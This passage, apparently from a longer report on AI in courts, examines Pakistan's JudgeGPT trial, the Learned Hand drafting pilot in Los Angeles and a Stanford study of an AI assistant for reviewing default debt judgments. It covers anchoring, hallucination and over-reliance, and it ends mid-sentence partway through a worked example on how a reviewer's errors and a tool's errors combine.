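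Under this practice, the judge still writes the judgment and may have second thoughts while writing it. A chatbot given only the judgment could detect that paragraph 12 dates a message before the sale of the car and paragraph 30 dates it afterwards, but not that both dates are wrong or that the judge has overlooked a witness.

Even a small edit for clarity needs checking. Changing "the mechanic may have been mistaken" to "the mechanic was mistaken" makes the sentence clearer, but it also adds a finding that the judge may have avoided on purpose.

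Birss thinks this check makes his judgments better. He may well be right, but nobody appears to have tested it, for instance by asking lawyers to compare his versions from before and after the check without knowing which was which. Rodriguez's chambers use another tool, Clearbrief, in a similar way. It scores how well the cited source supports each sentence of a draft opinion, so it checks the draft against something outside the text.

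### What deciding first leaves unprotected

Deciding on a sentence before opening the tool would have kept the Rotterdam judges from anchoring on one it proposed, but only if they had not used AI earlier in the case. Some courts' rules allow such early use. In its reply to the European judges' survey, Norway says that AI may improve the language of a judgment once the judge has fully developed the legal reasoning, and that it may summarise the parties' factual disagreements before the hearing. A Norwegian judge could follow both rules and still form a view of the case from an AI summary.

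The judge's prompt can also bias the draft. A presentation on using AI in Dutch courts, Hogeschool Leiden's *GAI als onderzoekstool binnen de Rechtspraak(?)* (2026), advises against words such as "unreasonable", "intent" or "guilt" in prompts about a criminal file, because the model then selects facts that fit them. This is practical advice, not an experimental finding, but it is consistent with what happened when Rodriguez changed his prompt. A judge who decides before drafting can hardly avoid such words, because the prompt has to state the decision. If the judge asks why the garage acted fraudulently, the tool will select the facts that point to fraud.

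The model may even add a fact that the decision depends on. Beekhof and de Kluiver, both lawyers at a Dutch district court, give the example of a dispute over a defective car. The file shows that the car went to a garage several times, or that someone phoned the seller for advice, but neither party has said whether the buyer complained to the seller in time. A language model might present a timely complaint as an established fact, because buyers in such disputes often do complain.

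Under Dutch law, a buyer who does not complain promptly can lose the claim, so the invented complaint would hide the kind of gap a judge finds when writing the reasons. Relying on it would also be unlawful, because Dutch judges may not add such facts on their own. To catch it, the judge would have to check every factual sentence against the file, which uses up some of the time the tool saved.

How much judges lose by not writing depends on the case. In a routine flight claim, a judge who selects a paragraph about storms probably loses little, because judges have worked through that reasoning many times. The risk is that the judge treats an unusual case as routine. A judge who leaves the reasons for a criminal sentence to a tool loses more, because those reasons have to connect the punishment to the particular defendant.

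Rodriguez argues that uncritical copying is nothing new, because a lazy judge could always copy from the winning party's brief. But a judge knows that a brief is partisan, and the other party has had a chance to answer it, whereas the parties usually do not see an AI draft. Beekhof and de Kluiver warn that AI output can steer a judge's reading of the file even if the judgment never openly relies on it, and the parties cannot object to an influence they do not know about.

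A judge might also read a machine's text more critically than their own, given the distrust found in the Czech experiment on labelled documents. That distrust could help the judge notice an invented fact or a clumsy argument. It is less likely to help with the decision itself, because the judge already agrees with the draft's conclusion.

Researchers could test this by giving judges a file with a hidden gap, such as the missing complaint about the car, and asking each judge to decide the case. Half would then write their own reasons, while the other half would edit an AI draft based on their decision. If fewer judges in the second group changed their minds, using the drafts would have led some judges to keep decisions they would have corrected had they written the reasons themselves. No court or research group appears to have published such an experiment.

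## A randomized trial of an AI assistant among judges in Pakistan

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to groups with or without JudgeGPT, an AI assistant they had built with the country's judiciary. They estimate that a district court in which a fifth of the judges had the tool and training resolved 6.3 percent more cases a year, with no rise in appeals. The courts in Frankfurt, Rotterdam and Taiwan published no comparison of judges working with and without their tools.

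Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In 2024 it had 2.26 million pending cases, 82 percent of them in the trial courts. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University, quotes Mehmood as recalling that the judges were "more techno-optimist than we were" because the delays were so long. Some already used commercial chatbots, which often made up case law when asked about Pakistani law.

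### How JudgeGPT finds the law

JudgeGPT is a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. It uses retrieval-augmented generation to make invented precedents less likely. The system searches a collection of documents, then gives the language model the passages it found along with the user's question.

The collection holds 129,235 documents. Of these, 943 are statutes and the rest are court opinions from 1900 to 2024, mostly from a database that Pakistani judges already use for drafting. The researchers cut each document into passages of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), with a small overlap so that text near a cut keeps some of its context. When a judge asks a question, the system chooses search terms, ranks the passages and adds the top ten to the question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that open the retrieved passages.

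The ranking uses BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. In its usual form, a passage's score is a sum over the search words:

score = Σ *w* · *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *kL*)

Here *f* is the number of times a word appears in the passage, and *w* is a weight that is higher for words that are rare in the collection. *L* corrects for the passage's length and equals 1 for a passage of average length. The constant *k*, often about 1.2, limits how much repetition adds to the score. When *L* is 1 and *k* is 1.2, a word that appears once adds its weight to the score, while a word that appears ten times adds only 1.96 times its weight. A passage that mentions "bail" and "smuggling" once each can therefore outrank one that repeats "bail" ten times.

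The formula matches words, not meaning or legal authority. If a judge asks about a seller who "hid" damage, the system may miss a precedent about "concealment" unless it also searches for that word. A retrieved passage may set out the losing party's argument, or come from a judgment that a higher court later overruled. The judge can use the footnotes to check whether a passage supports the answer, but can't tell from them whether the search missed a better passage.

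A hidden set of instructions, called the system prompt, tells the model to assist a Pakistani judge "in all of his/her work", including research, summaries, translation and drafting. It also tells the model to cite only cases it has been given, which makes invented citations less likely but cannot rule them out. The published text of the prompt does not tell the model to decline when a judge asks who should win.

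### Three groups of judges

All three groups took a course, so the control judges were not simply left alone:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work | March 2024 (487 judges), September 2024 (492), February 2025 (218) |
| Generic course with access | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February 2025 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | February 2025 |

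The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with homework. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check answers against the sources. The Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges, asked for a larger targeted group because so many judges wanted the tool.

The sample covers about half of the country's trial judges, all of whom volunteered. Those who signed up may have been more open to AI or more comfortable with computers than other judges, so the results may not apply to a court that requires every judge to use such a tool.

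Access alone led to little use. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts on average, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for judges with access and the generic course. Use also declined over time, from 692 active JudgeGPT users in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of 1,531 registered accounts.

The control judges could still use other chatbots. In the follow-up survey, 55 percent of them said they used GPT or another AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Targeted training with access raised that share by 13 percentage points. Comparisons with the control group are therefore between heavier and lighter users of AI, and may understate the difference between using AI and not using it at all.

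### Cases resolved and appeals

Pakistan's court statistics count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues calculated what share of each district's judges had received JudgeGPT with targeted training in March 2024. They tested whether districts with a higher share resolved more cases in 2024, relative to their own record since 2021 and to the national change.

The estimate is 9,239 extra cases a year for a district in which every judge had the tool and the training. No district was meant to reach that level, so the researchers scale the estimate down. In the median district, about 20 percent of judges had both, which implies 0.20 × 9,239, or about 1,848 extra cases a year. This is 6.3 percent of the average of 29,201 cases per district per year.

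The researchers counted appeals that go to another judge within the trial courts. Parties filed an average of 19.4 of these appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. At 20 percent exposure, the researchers estimate that appeals fell by less than 0.2 per 1,000, but the statistical evidence for this drop is weak. Judges who had the tool did not report longer hours or a heavier workload. The researchers conclude that the extra cases do not appear to have reduced quality.

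The appeal figures make it less likely that judges are rushing out obviously defective rulings and drawing objections from large numbers of losing parties. They are less informative about subtler errors, because a party may lack the money to appeal or may never learn that a sentence in the judgment came from a machine. Appeals to the High Courts also take years, so the researchers cannot yet say how often those courts reverse rulings made with JudgeGPT.

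### Whether the gain is plausible

If 20 percent of judges produced the whole 6.3 percent increase, those judges must have resolved about 32 percent more cases (0.063/0.20). The researchers assume nearly the same increase in their cost calculation, where a judge who normally decides 115 cases a month decides another 38.5 with JudgeGPT, or 33 percent more.

For comparison, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that an AI assistant helped customer support agents resolve about 15 percent more issues per hour. Those agents could use its suggestions throughout their conversations, but judges also have to hear witnesses, wait for lawyers and adjourn hearings, which JudgeGPT does not speed up.

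The usage records make the figure of 38.5 extra cases a month even harder to accept. From March to August 2024, when only the first wave of judges and some test users had accounts, about 500 users held roughly 30,300 conversations with JudgeGPT, or about ten per user per month. Each conversation would have to lead to almost four additional rulings to explain the figure. This is not impossible, because a judge can reuse one template order in many similar cases. But some of the conversations were probably homework for the course, and by August only 206 of the 507 accounts were active.

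Spillovers could reduce the gain required of each judge, since colleagues without access may have copied a useful template. The second wave of 492 judges also contributed to the 2024 totals after receiving the tool in September. However, the first wave had the tool for only about nine months of the year, so its monthly gain would have to be larger than 38.5 cases. The researchers found no sign of spillovers, but they tested for them using survey answers about AI, not cases resolved.

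A second problem is that a district's exposure did not depend entirely on chance. According to the registered design, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up in February 2024, and a lottery gave 487 of them the tool at once while 492 waited until September. The lottery decided which volunteers went first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. A district with an energetic chief judge might have had many volunteers and also cleared more cases in 2024 for other reasons. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences between districts beforehand, and they adjusted for the number of judges and vacancies. These steps cannot rule out the influence of other changes in the same districts in 2024.

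That year was also unusual because Pakistan's courts closed 4.96 million cases in 2024, 50 percent more than the 3.30 million closed in 2023. Fewer than a thousand judges using a chatbot cannot account for an increase that large. The total had also fallen from 3.74 million in 2021 to 1.80 million in 2022. Swings of this size suggest changes in how courts closed or recorded cases. The analysis subtracts the average change across districts, but closures in a few large districts may have risen far more than the average.

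Large districts matter because the courts vary so much in size. The median district resolves 11,731 cases a year, while the average is 29,201. In the median district, 1,848 more cases would be a 16 percent increase, or nearly 80 percent per judge with the tool, which is hardly believable.

The summary table lists, without explanation, a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48 for the share of judges with the tool, which cannot exceed 1. The table gives the standard deviation as 4.89, while the text gives it as 0.20. The error may be only in the table, but if the main analysis used the same values, a handful of districts could be driving the result. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time, which is somewhat reassuring, but they would need to correct or explain the variable before anyone relies on the 6.3 percent figure.

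The plan the researchers registered before the trial did not list court statistics among the outcomes. They explain that those records became available only later, through their work with the judiciary. The explanation is reasonable, but a result for an unregistered outcome needs more confirmation than a result for a registered one.

JudgeGPT may well have helped some judges work faster, but I would not use 6.3 percent to plan how many judges a country needs. The researchers' estimate of $38.50 saved for every dollar spent depends on the same 33 percent gain per judge. It also excludes the labour of building and maintaining the tool, and includes savings that would arise only if the courts employed fewer judges.

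A stronger test may still be possible. Between March and September 2024, 487 judges had JudgeGPT and 492 were waiting for it, and only a lottery had decided which judges were in each group. If the courts can count the cases each judge resolved in that period, comparing the two groups would directly test whether access to JudgeGPT affected that number, regardless of which districts had more volunteers.

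### Opinions before and after

The trial also examined the text of about 4,000 opinions, which the researchers collected from judges through the courses because Pakistan does not systematically digitise lower-court rulings. Judges may have submitted their better work, and those learning to use JudgeGPT may have taken particular care over opinions they knew their teachers would read.

Software that detects AI-written text classified about 15 percent of the control group's text as AI-generated. Access with targeted training raised this share by an estimated 8.5 percentage points, based on 191 judges across all groups. Such software makes mistakes, but the difference is consistent with the usage records. The opinions' length, readability and number of references to statutes and precedents did not change significantly.

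To measure quality, the language model GPT-5-mini compared pairs of opinions by the same judge, one from before the course and one from after it, without being told which was which. It rated each pair from −2 to +2 on clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality. In the control group, it rated the later opinion higher in 42 percent of comparisons. The estimate for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training is 59 percent.

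The 17-point difference is based on only 259 judges and has a standard error of 8.8 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 34 points. The effect is not significant in a more cautious test of both groups with access together (*p* = 0.19). The result is reasonable evidence against a large decline in writing quality, but weak evidence of an improvement.

Two Pakistani lawyers checked the model's ratings on 90 pairs of opinions. Leaving out ties, the comparisons agreed this often:

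| Who compared the opinions | Chose the same opinion as better |
|---|---|
| The two lawyers with each other | 73.0% |
| The lawyers with GPT-5-mini | 70.6% |
| GPT-5-mini with the lawyers, where both lawyers agreed | 75.9% |

By chance, two readers would agree about half the time. The model therefore predicts one lawyer's preference nearly as well as another lawyer would, though lawyers disagree with each other in more than a quarter of cases. A GPT model might also tend to choose prose that another GPT model has polished, and so might lawyers.

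Neither the lawyers nor the model had the case files, so their scores could reflect how clearly an opinion presented its facts but not whether those facts matched the evidence. Suppose a judge in the used-car dispute wrote that the mechanic had admitted knowing about the accident, when the mechanic had admitted only to seeing a scratch. The false version would make the reasoning look stronger and could raise the opinion's score.

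The quality estimate for judges who had access to JudgeGPT but took only the generic course is also positive, but it is far too imprecise to interpret. The paper's ethics appendix warns that access without targeted training may lower quality compared with no access. The published quality results neither support nor disprove this warning.

The researchers also used a language model to score opinions for bias against women and for appeals to Islamic authority beyond what the case required. They found no clear effect of JudgeGPT on either. The scores measure only the language of the opinions, so they cannot show whether women or religious minorities won more or less often.

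### What judges asked for

The chat logs come closest to showing how the judges used the tool in their thinking. The researchers classified each conversation by what the judge appeared to want, using only the judge's prompts to JudgeGPT.

Nearly 60 percent of prompts sought information about law, procedure or legal concepts. One judge, for example, asked whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a family suit. About a fifth asked JudgeGPT to do a task the judge had already specified, such as correcting the grammar of a judgment or drafting an order for an acquittal. These prompts correspond roughly to decision-first use.

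In another fifth of conversations, the judge supplied the facts or a document and left the tool to assess the outcome, develop the reasons or write the opinion. These conversations are the closest to draft-first use. Users had held about 135,000 conversations with JudgeGPT by May 2026. If the same share applies to all of them, about 27,000 were of this kind.

Judges also asked the assistant for an outcome, though less often. One judge summarised in a few lines a dispute between two brothers over a business that one of them had run since their father's death. The other brother claimed that the business had belonged to the father. The brother who ran it replied that only the land had been the father's and that he had built the business himself. The judge then asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

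The answer to that question depends on who founded and paid for the business, and the judge's message contained no evidence about either. JudgeGPT could explain the law on inheritance and accounts, but it would have to guess at the disputed fact to name a winner. Such requests made up about 8 percent of a judge's conversations on average but less than 1 percent for the median judge, so a minority of judges made most of them.

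The logs do not record what a judge thought before typing. Someone who asks whether to grant bail may have no view yet, or may have decided and want to check whether the tool gives the same answer. A request for information can also affect the outcome of a case. If JudgeGPT gives the wrong time limit for a claim and the judge relies on it, the claimant loses even though the judge never asked the tool for a decision.

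Targeted training led judges to use a larger share of their conversations with JudgeGPT for improving text and summarising documents, compared with judges who had access and the generic course. They used a smaller share for open legal questions, which the targeted course had warned were prone to hallucination. They also seemed more likely to make the decision themselves and then ask JudgeGPT to put it into words. Mehmood and colleagues see this as a sign that training helped judges keep control.

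That is a fair reading of the shares, but trained judges also used the tool much more. Suppose a judge without targeted training sends 50 prompts and hands over substance in 30 percent of them, while a trained judge sends 200 and does so in 15 percent. The trained judge hands over substance in 30 prompts, twice as many as the other judge's 15. A court that wants to protect judicial conviction would need to track both the share and the number.

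### Whether any case came out differently

The trial does not measure whether JudgeGPT changed who won any case. Each judge decided different cases, and the researchers do not report whether judges with the tool granted bail, convicted defendants or ruled for claimants more often than judges without it. The trial also cannot measure over-reliance, because that requires knowing the correct answer on each point, as Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues did in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026).

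Mehmood and colleagues think the time saved came from recurring tasks such as organising facts, structuring arguments and improving language, with the final legal judgment left to the judge. This fits the most common uses in the logs. But judges could also have become faster by spending less time testing their conclusions, and the number of resolved cases would rise either way. A judge who no longer writes the account of the evidence saves time but may miss a gap that writing it would have exposed.

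Comparing outcomes would at least detect a general shift, such as judges with JudgeGPT granting bail noticeably more often. It could miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out, as happened with the risk scores in Dane County. The researchers could also check how often judgments matched JudgeGPT's answer when a judge had asked it what to decide. Frequent disagreement would show that judges do not simply adopt the answer, though agreement would not prove that they defer to it.

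The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* argues that the trial's productivity gains are probably a minimum, because newer models write better and hallucinate less than GPT-4. Newer models may save more time, but the remaining errors in their drafts may also be harder to notice, so they would not necessarily influence judges less. The article's headline also goes beyond the trial's findings, because the trial counted resolved cases and did not test whether the backlog shrank.

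### The Supreme Court's remarks and reactions in Pakistan

While the trial was under way, Pakistan's Supreme Court described JudgeGPT in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed* as tailored to the country's statutes, procedure and case law, but warned that judges who use it must verify the references it generates and preserve human oversight. Jamali (2025), a trial judge in Sindh, writes in a case note that the ruling paved the way for AI in Pakistan's judicial system. IPRI (2025), a policy institute in Islamabad, writes that under the ruling AI must support human judges, not replace them.

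Syed Mansoor Ali Shah, one of the two Supreme Court judges in the case, had a leading role in the judiciary's technology programme, and the researchers thank him for his guidance on developing and introducing JudgeGPT. His court's remarks carry legal authority, but they are not an independent assessment of the tool. The trial is not independent either, because the tool's developers conducted it.

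A judge can meet the duty to verify every reference and still start from the tool's view of who should win.

Salman Mansoor, secretary of the Supreme Court Bar Association, told Nukta, a news site, that the ruling was a progressive step but that Pakistan had not yet had a proper public debate. He doubted that a machine could understand justice and said people rely on a human being to consider feelings, morality and equity as well as logic. In April 2026 the judiciary issued national guidelines on AI. According to ARY News' *AI to be used in Pakistani courts* (2026), the Supreme Court said judges' authority over verdicts would remain unchanged.

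In October 2026, after the trial's results had appeared, the barrister Salahuddin Ahmed warned that using AI in rulings could lead judges to decide cases wrongly (Geo News, *AI use in judicial rulings can lead to erroneous judgments*, 2026). Training might reduce such errors, but Pakistan has no mandatory or systemic training in these tools, according to *Pakistan*, an overview of AI in criminal justice from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

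## Draft rulings and default judgment checks in Los Angeles

The Pakistani trial could not measure over-reliance, but researchers at Stanford University have measured it in one narrow kind of case from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. Their tool, the Default Assistant, checks whether uncontested debt claims meet a fixed list of legal requirements. The same court is also testing Learned Hand, a commercial tool that drafts rulings on contested motions. Neither the court nor the company has published test results for Learned Hand.

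### How Learned Hand prepares a ruling

Shlomo Klapper, a former federal law clerk, founded Learned Hand in 2024. Its pilot in Los Angeles began in February 2026 with six civil judges and their research attorneys. According to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), the contract is worth roughly $314,000, and the tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

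A judge or research attorney uploads the case file and selects the type of motion. In a joint announcement with the court, Learned Hand says the tool then organises the record, researches the law, analyses the motion, writes a draft and verifies the citations. Legaltech Hub's *Learned Hand AI* lists the motions the tool covers, including demurrers, which argue that the complaint would fail even if everything in it were true, and motions for summary judgment, which ask the court to decide without a trial because no important fact is in real dispute. On the LawNext podcast episode *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026), Klapper says he also wants the tool to point out where lawyers have stretched the truth.

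The main product is a draft of a tentative ruling. Many California judges announce before a hearing how they are inclined to rule, so that the lawyers can address the judge's reasoning. If the dispute over the used car came before one of the six judges, the garage might ask for summary judgment. The judge would upload the contract, the messages and the testimony, and might get back a draft denying the motion because the message about the car's "history" leaves open whether the garage concealed the accident. This would be draft-first use if the judge had not already decided how to rule.

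The tool can also use samples of a judge's writing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026). This saves some editing, but it could make the draft harder to criticise, because a judge may lose some of the distrust seen in the Czech labelling experiment when the draft sounds like their own prose. Nobody appears to have tested this. Old rulings show how the judge decided cases as well as how they write, so a draft modelled on them might repeat the judge's habits in deciding cases.

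Klapper's answer to the risk of hallucination is Deep Verify, which checks every sentence of a draft order against its sources and gives the judge links to them. In National Law Review's *The Michigan Supreme Court Contracts with Learned Hand for Purpose-Built Judicial AI*, he calls the system "a closed universe" that draws only on verified legal authorities and guidance from the court. The makers of other leading legal research tools had said that retrieval would solve the problem, but an evaluation cited in *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) found that those tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. That evaluation dates from 2024 and did not include Learned Hand, so it gives no estimate of this tool's error rate, but it is a good reason to ask the company for one.

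### Live cases and what the parties learn

It is unclear whether judges have used the tool in any live case. In March 2026, court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling. This implies use in live cases, since a motion already decided needs no tentative ruling. In May, a court spokesperson told CalMatters that the court was testing the tool on decided motions, separately from live cases, and was several months or even years away from introducing such a tool. The contract permits testing on live cases.

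The court would not say whether plaintiffs know it is testing the tool on their cases. Its policy requires disclosure only if generative AI wrote an entire document. Judges in the pilot have to edit every draft, so the disclosure requirement might never apply to a ruling drafted by Learned Hand, even if the judge changed very little.

Tentative rulings give the parties some protection they lacked in Rotterdam or Texas. If the draft misreads the mechanic's testimony and the judge publishes it as a tentative ruling, the buyer's lawyer can point out the mistake at the hearing. But the lawyer will probably assume that the passage reflects the judge's own reading, and may argue differently than if they knew a machine had summarised the testimony.

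Beyond civil motions, the contract includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. It names two kinds of criminal motion, those to exclude evidence from a trial and those seeking relief after a conviction. According to a judge who attended a lunch in March, two colleagues who lead the court's criminal branch said there that the tool might one day generate tentative decisions on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. Klapper and the court's chief executive, David Slayton, denied any such plan. A spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits this use but said that it had not begun.

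Neighbouring Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement with the company. Seven of its attorneys use the tool, mainly for research memos, and the court says it does not use the tool for tentative rulings. When Klapper asked Riverside's executives which motions gave them the most trouble, one named disputes over evidence and attorney fees. For criminal cases, the court suggested those with the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences. The tool could save the most time on those files, but a judge is also least likely to notice what a draft of them leaves out.

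### The company's case and its critics

Klapper argues that courts cannot clear their backlog by hiring, particularly now that people without lawyers use chatbots to write and file lawsuits. He remembers cases that sat on his desk for nearly a year because he did not have five spare hours to read the motions. His argument is serious because waiting a year for a ruling harms a claimant, and a judge who then skims the file may not form a careful view of it either.

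He also argues that people can test a machine for bias more easily than they can test a judge, and in principle he is right. A researcher can run the same file through a model a hundred times with different names, but can't do this with a judge, who would remember the first reading. This only helps if someone runs the tests and publishes the results. Learned Hand told CalMatters that it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had published no results by May 2026.

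The county's chief prosecutor, Nathan Hochman, accepts that AI could save time on motions for summary judgment, which often repeat the same case law, but he objects to having it draft rulings. He told the Los Angeles Times that even a law clerk's proposed result greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. A judge outside the pilot said anonymously that a draft becomes the reference point even for someone who does not adopt it.

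The anchoring experiments support this worry for decisions about numbers but do not settle how strongly a draft influences which side the judge picks. Hochman's argument also counts against clerks' drafts, which the court cites as a precedent in defending the pilot, so the objection is about when the judge reads the draft. The published rule requires judges to review and edit the draft but does not say they must decide before opening it. Samantha Jessner, one of the pilot's judges, told Wu that her own practice is to decide first.

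### What the pilot's evaluation could measure

Slayton says the court will evaluate the tool every quarter before deciding whether to extend it. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the criteria are the same as for law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing.

A draft can meet all these criteria and still change who wins. On a close motion, two good clerks could write equally sound drafts for opposite results. Both would score well in the evaluation, and a judge who saw only one might adopt it.

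Testing the tool on motions that judges have already decided without it would also be useful, because the court could count how often the draft proposes a different winner. Before the Michigan Supreme Court signed a contract for Learned Hand, which it uses for applications for permission to appeal, staff compared the tool's output with the court's own work from past cases. This kind of comparison shows where a draft would differ from the judge's ruling, but not how often the judge would defer to the draft, which is the quantity *J* from the bail trials.

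Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand* reports that Clio, which sells software to law firms, has announced its acquisition of Learned Hand. Lawyers and the judges they appear before could therefore use tools from the same company, as many already do with Westlaw and Lexis.

### Four minutes for each debt claim

A court can enter a default judgment when the defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles this is the normal outcome of a debt claim, because only 6 percent of defendants respond. Many plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid credit card accounts from banks and sue to collect them. When the defendant is not there to object, the court itself has to find defects such as a debt that is too old or an amount that is wrong.

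The court's staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. Worledge and colleagues used the weekly numbers of requests and attorney hours to estimate that each request gets about four minutes. An average file has about 55 pages, which leaves less than five seconds a page.

To find out what errors accompany this speed, the researchers audited 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted default judgment. A lawyer trained law students to check each file against guidelines that the team had written with the court's judges and attorneys. Three students checked every case, taking 14 minutes on average, and the majority answer counted as correct. In 4 percent of cases, they found major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10 percent, the debt buyer had asked for more than its complaint allowed, so the court should have reduced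 the judgment. In 32 percent, the debt buyer should have corrected its papers before the court granted judgment.

The 4 percent represents only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 8 percent. At 30,000 requests a year, 4 percent would mean 1,200 people a year owing money under judgments the court should have refused. The court does not seem to have screened requests strictly. In a sample of 92, it rejected none on the grounds the audit covered, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

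### How the Default Assistant cites its evidence

The tool breaks the review into seven requirements and most of those into smaller yes-or-no questions. For example, a debt buyer legally has four years from the last payment to sue. Suppose a debt buyer sues in March 2024 and, according to its complaint, the last payment was in May 2020. The claim would be on time, but if a bank statement on page 31 shows that the last payment was in January 2020, the deadline passed in January 2024 and the court should refuse judgment.

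To answer such a question, the software first turns the scanned pages into text and searches them by meaning, returning the four or ten pages that seem most relevant. A language model, GPT-4.1, then picks out the quotations and tables it needs. An ordinary program looks for each of these in the original file, replaces the model's version with an exact copy and discards anything it cannot find. The model then writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the surviving quotations. The reviewer can click a citation to see the page with the passage highlighted.

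Because the quotations come first, the model cannot write its answer and then look for text that seems to support it. The matching step stops invented quotations from reaching the reviewer. The search may still miss page 31, or the model may quote the page correctly but misinterpret it, for instance by treating the date of a late fee as the date of a payment.

Worledge and colleagues also tested whether the tool treats defendants differently. They replaced the defendants' names in 155 files with names that suggest a particular race and gender, and average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. Other clues to a person's background, such as addresses and purchases, stayed in the files, so the result is good evidence only about the effect of names.

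### The experiment with 66 law students

The researchers then randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the tool. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases with a limit of ten minutes per case. Both groups worked through the same checklist on screen. This produced 204 reviews in each group, covering cases that the researchers had not used to develop the tool. The last three columns give the share of correct answers:

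| Requirement | What the file must show | Students alone | Students with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | A documented date less than four years before the lawsuit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Charge-off balance | The amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | The last address the lender had | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of title | Every company that has bought the debt since | 88% | 93% | 92% |
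| Agreement to the debt | A contract or statement tying the defendant to the account | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | A signature by someone who knows the business records | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Matching amounts | A request for no more than the complaint sought | 90% | 91% | 93% |

On average, students with the tool were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster on each requirement. Their error rate was about 6 percent, compared with about 12 percent for students without the tool.

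Much of this gain came from fewer false alarms. Students working alone wrongly found a defect serious enough to prevent judgment in 18 percent of the files that had none, compared with 9 percent for students using the tool. Of the 11 reviews where such a defect existed, students alone caught eight and students with the tool caught nine, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether the tool helps people find the worst cases. The result is clearer for excessive amounts, where students alone caught 11 of 18 and students with the tool caught 17.

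The students without AI also did far better than the court, catching most of the serious defects when the court had caught none in its 92 requests. They had a checklist and up to ten minutes, while court staff average four minutes and have no such standard checklist. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist alone may raise accuracy. A court could introduce one immediately without buying any AI, but it would still have to find the extra time.

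### How often the students followed wrong advice

The study compares reviews of the same case by a student with the tool and a student without it. It counts a wrong recommendation as a cause of over-reliance if the student with the tool accepted it and the other student got the answer right. Because these are different people, some of the students who followed the tool might have made the same mistake without it.

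By this measure, over-reliance appeared across the requirements but affected only a few cases for each. Students caught most of the tool's mistakes. The paper gives no overall rate for either, but the accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. Seven requirements in 204 reviews make 1,428 answers. The tool alone would have got about 100 of them wrong, and students using it got about 90 wrong. If students caught more than half of the tool's mistakes, fewer than about 50 of their errors came from following it. The other 40 or more must have come from answering wrongly where the tool was right.

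Some of those 40 may be questions that students did not have time to finish, because the website marked unfinished questions as satisfied when the ten minutes ran out. Even so, the students did not approve everything on the screen. On six of the seven requirements, students using the tool were more accurate than either students without it or the tool alone, although the advantage over the tool alone was not statistically significant.

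The participants used a new tool for one evening and knew that researchers would check their answers. Court staff who use it for months and find it right nine times out of ten may stop opening the citations. A year-long study at the court is the next step and should show whether this happens.

### Why evidence can work better than an explanation

Several experiments that Worledge and colleagues cite found that explanations made people more likely to accept a tool's wrong recommendations, even though it seems natural to expect explanations to make the tool easier to correct.

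In the debt claim, for example, a tool might explain that the claim is timely because the last payment was in May 2020 and the debt buyer sued less than four years later. The reasoning is valid, but it would read the same if the last payment had actually been in January. The explanation gives the reviewer another reason to agree without helping them find the mistake. A link to the bank statement on page 31 lets them check the date in a few seconds.

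The tool's benefit depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to find it. To find the last payment in a 55-page file, a reviewer may have to read most of the pages, but to check a date on a highlighted page, they only have to look at that page. The experiment fits this account, because the tool reduced errors most reliably on the payment date, the balance and the address, all of which require a search through many pages. But reviewers worked with either the whole tool or no tool. Nobody saw recommendations with explanations but no citations, so the results cannot show how much of the benefit came from the citations.

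Citations are also less useful for confirming that something is missing from a file than for confirming that it is there. If the tool reports that no declaration supports the debtor's address, it has no passage to highlight, and the reviewer has to search the file to be sure. An accurate quotation can also mislead. May 2020 does appear in the complaint, but a reviewer who opens that link and stops there will approve the claim without seeing the bank statement.

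### When the reviewer and the tool both make mistakes

An invented example shows how such errors combine. Suppose that a reviewer working alone gets 10 percent of answers wrong, while a tool gets 6 percent wrong. When they work together, the reviewer catches 60 percent of the tool's errors but also wrongly overturns 2 percent of its correct answers. If *t* is the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *o* the share of correct answers that the reviewer overturns, then

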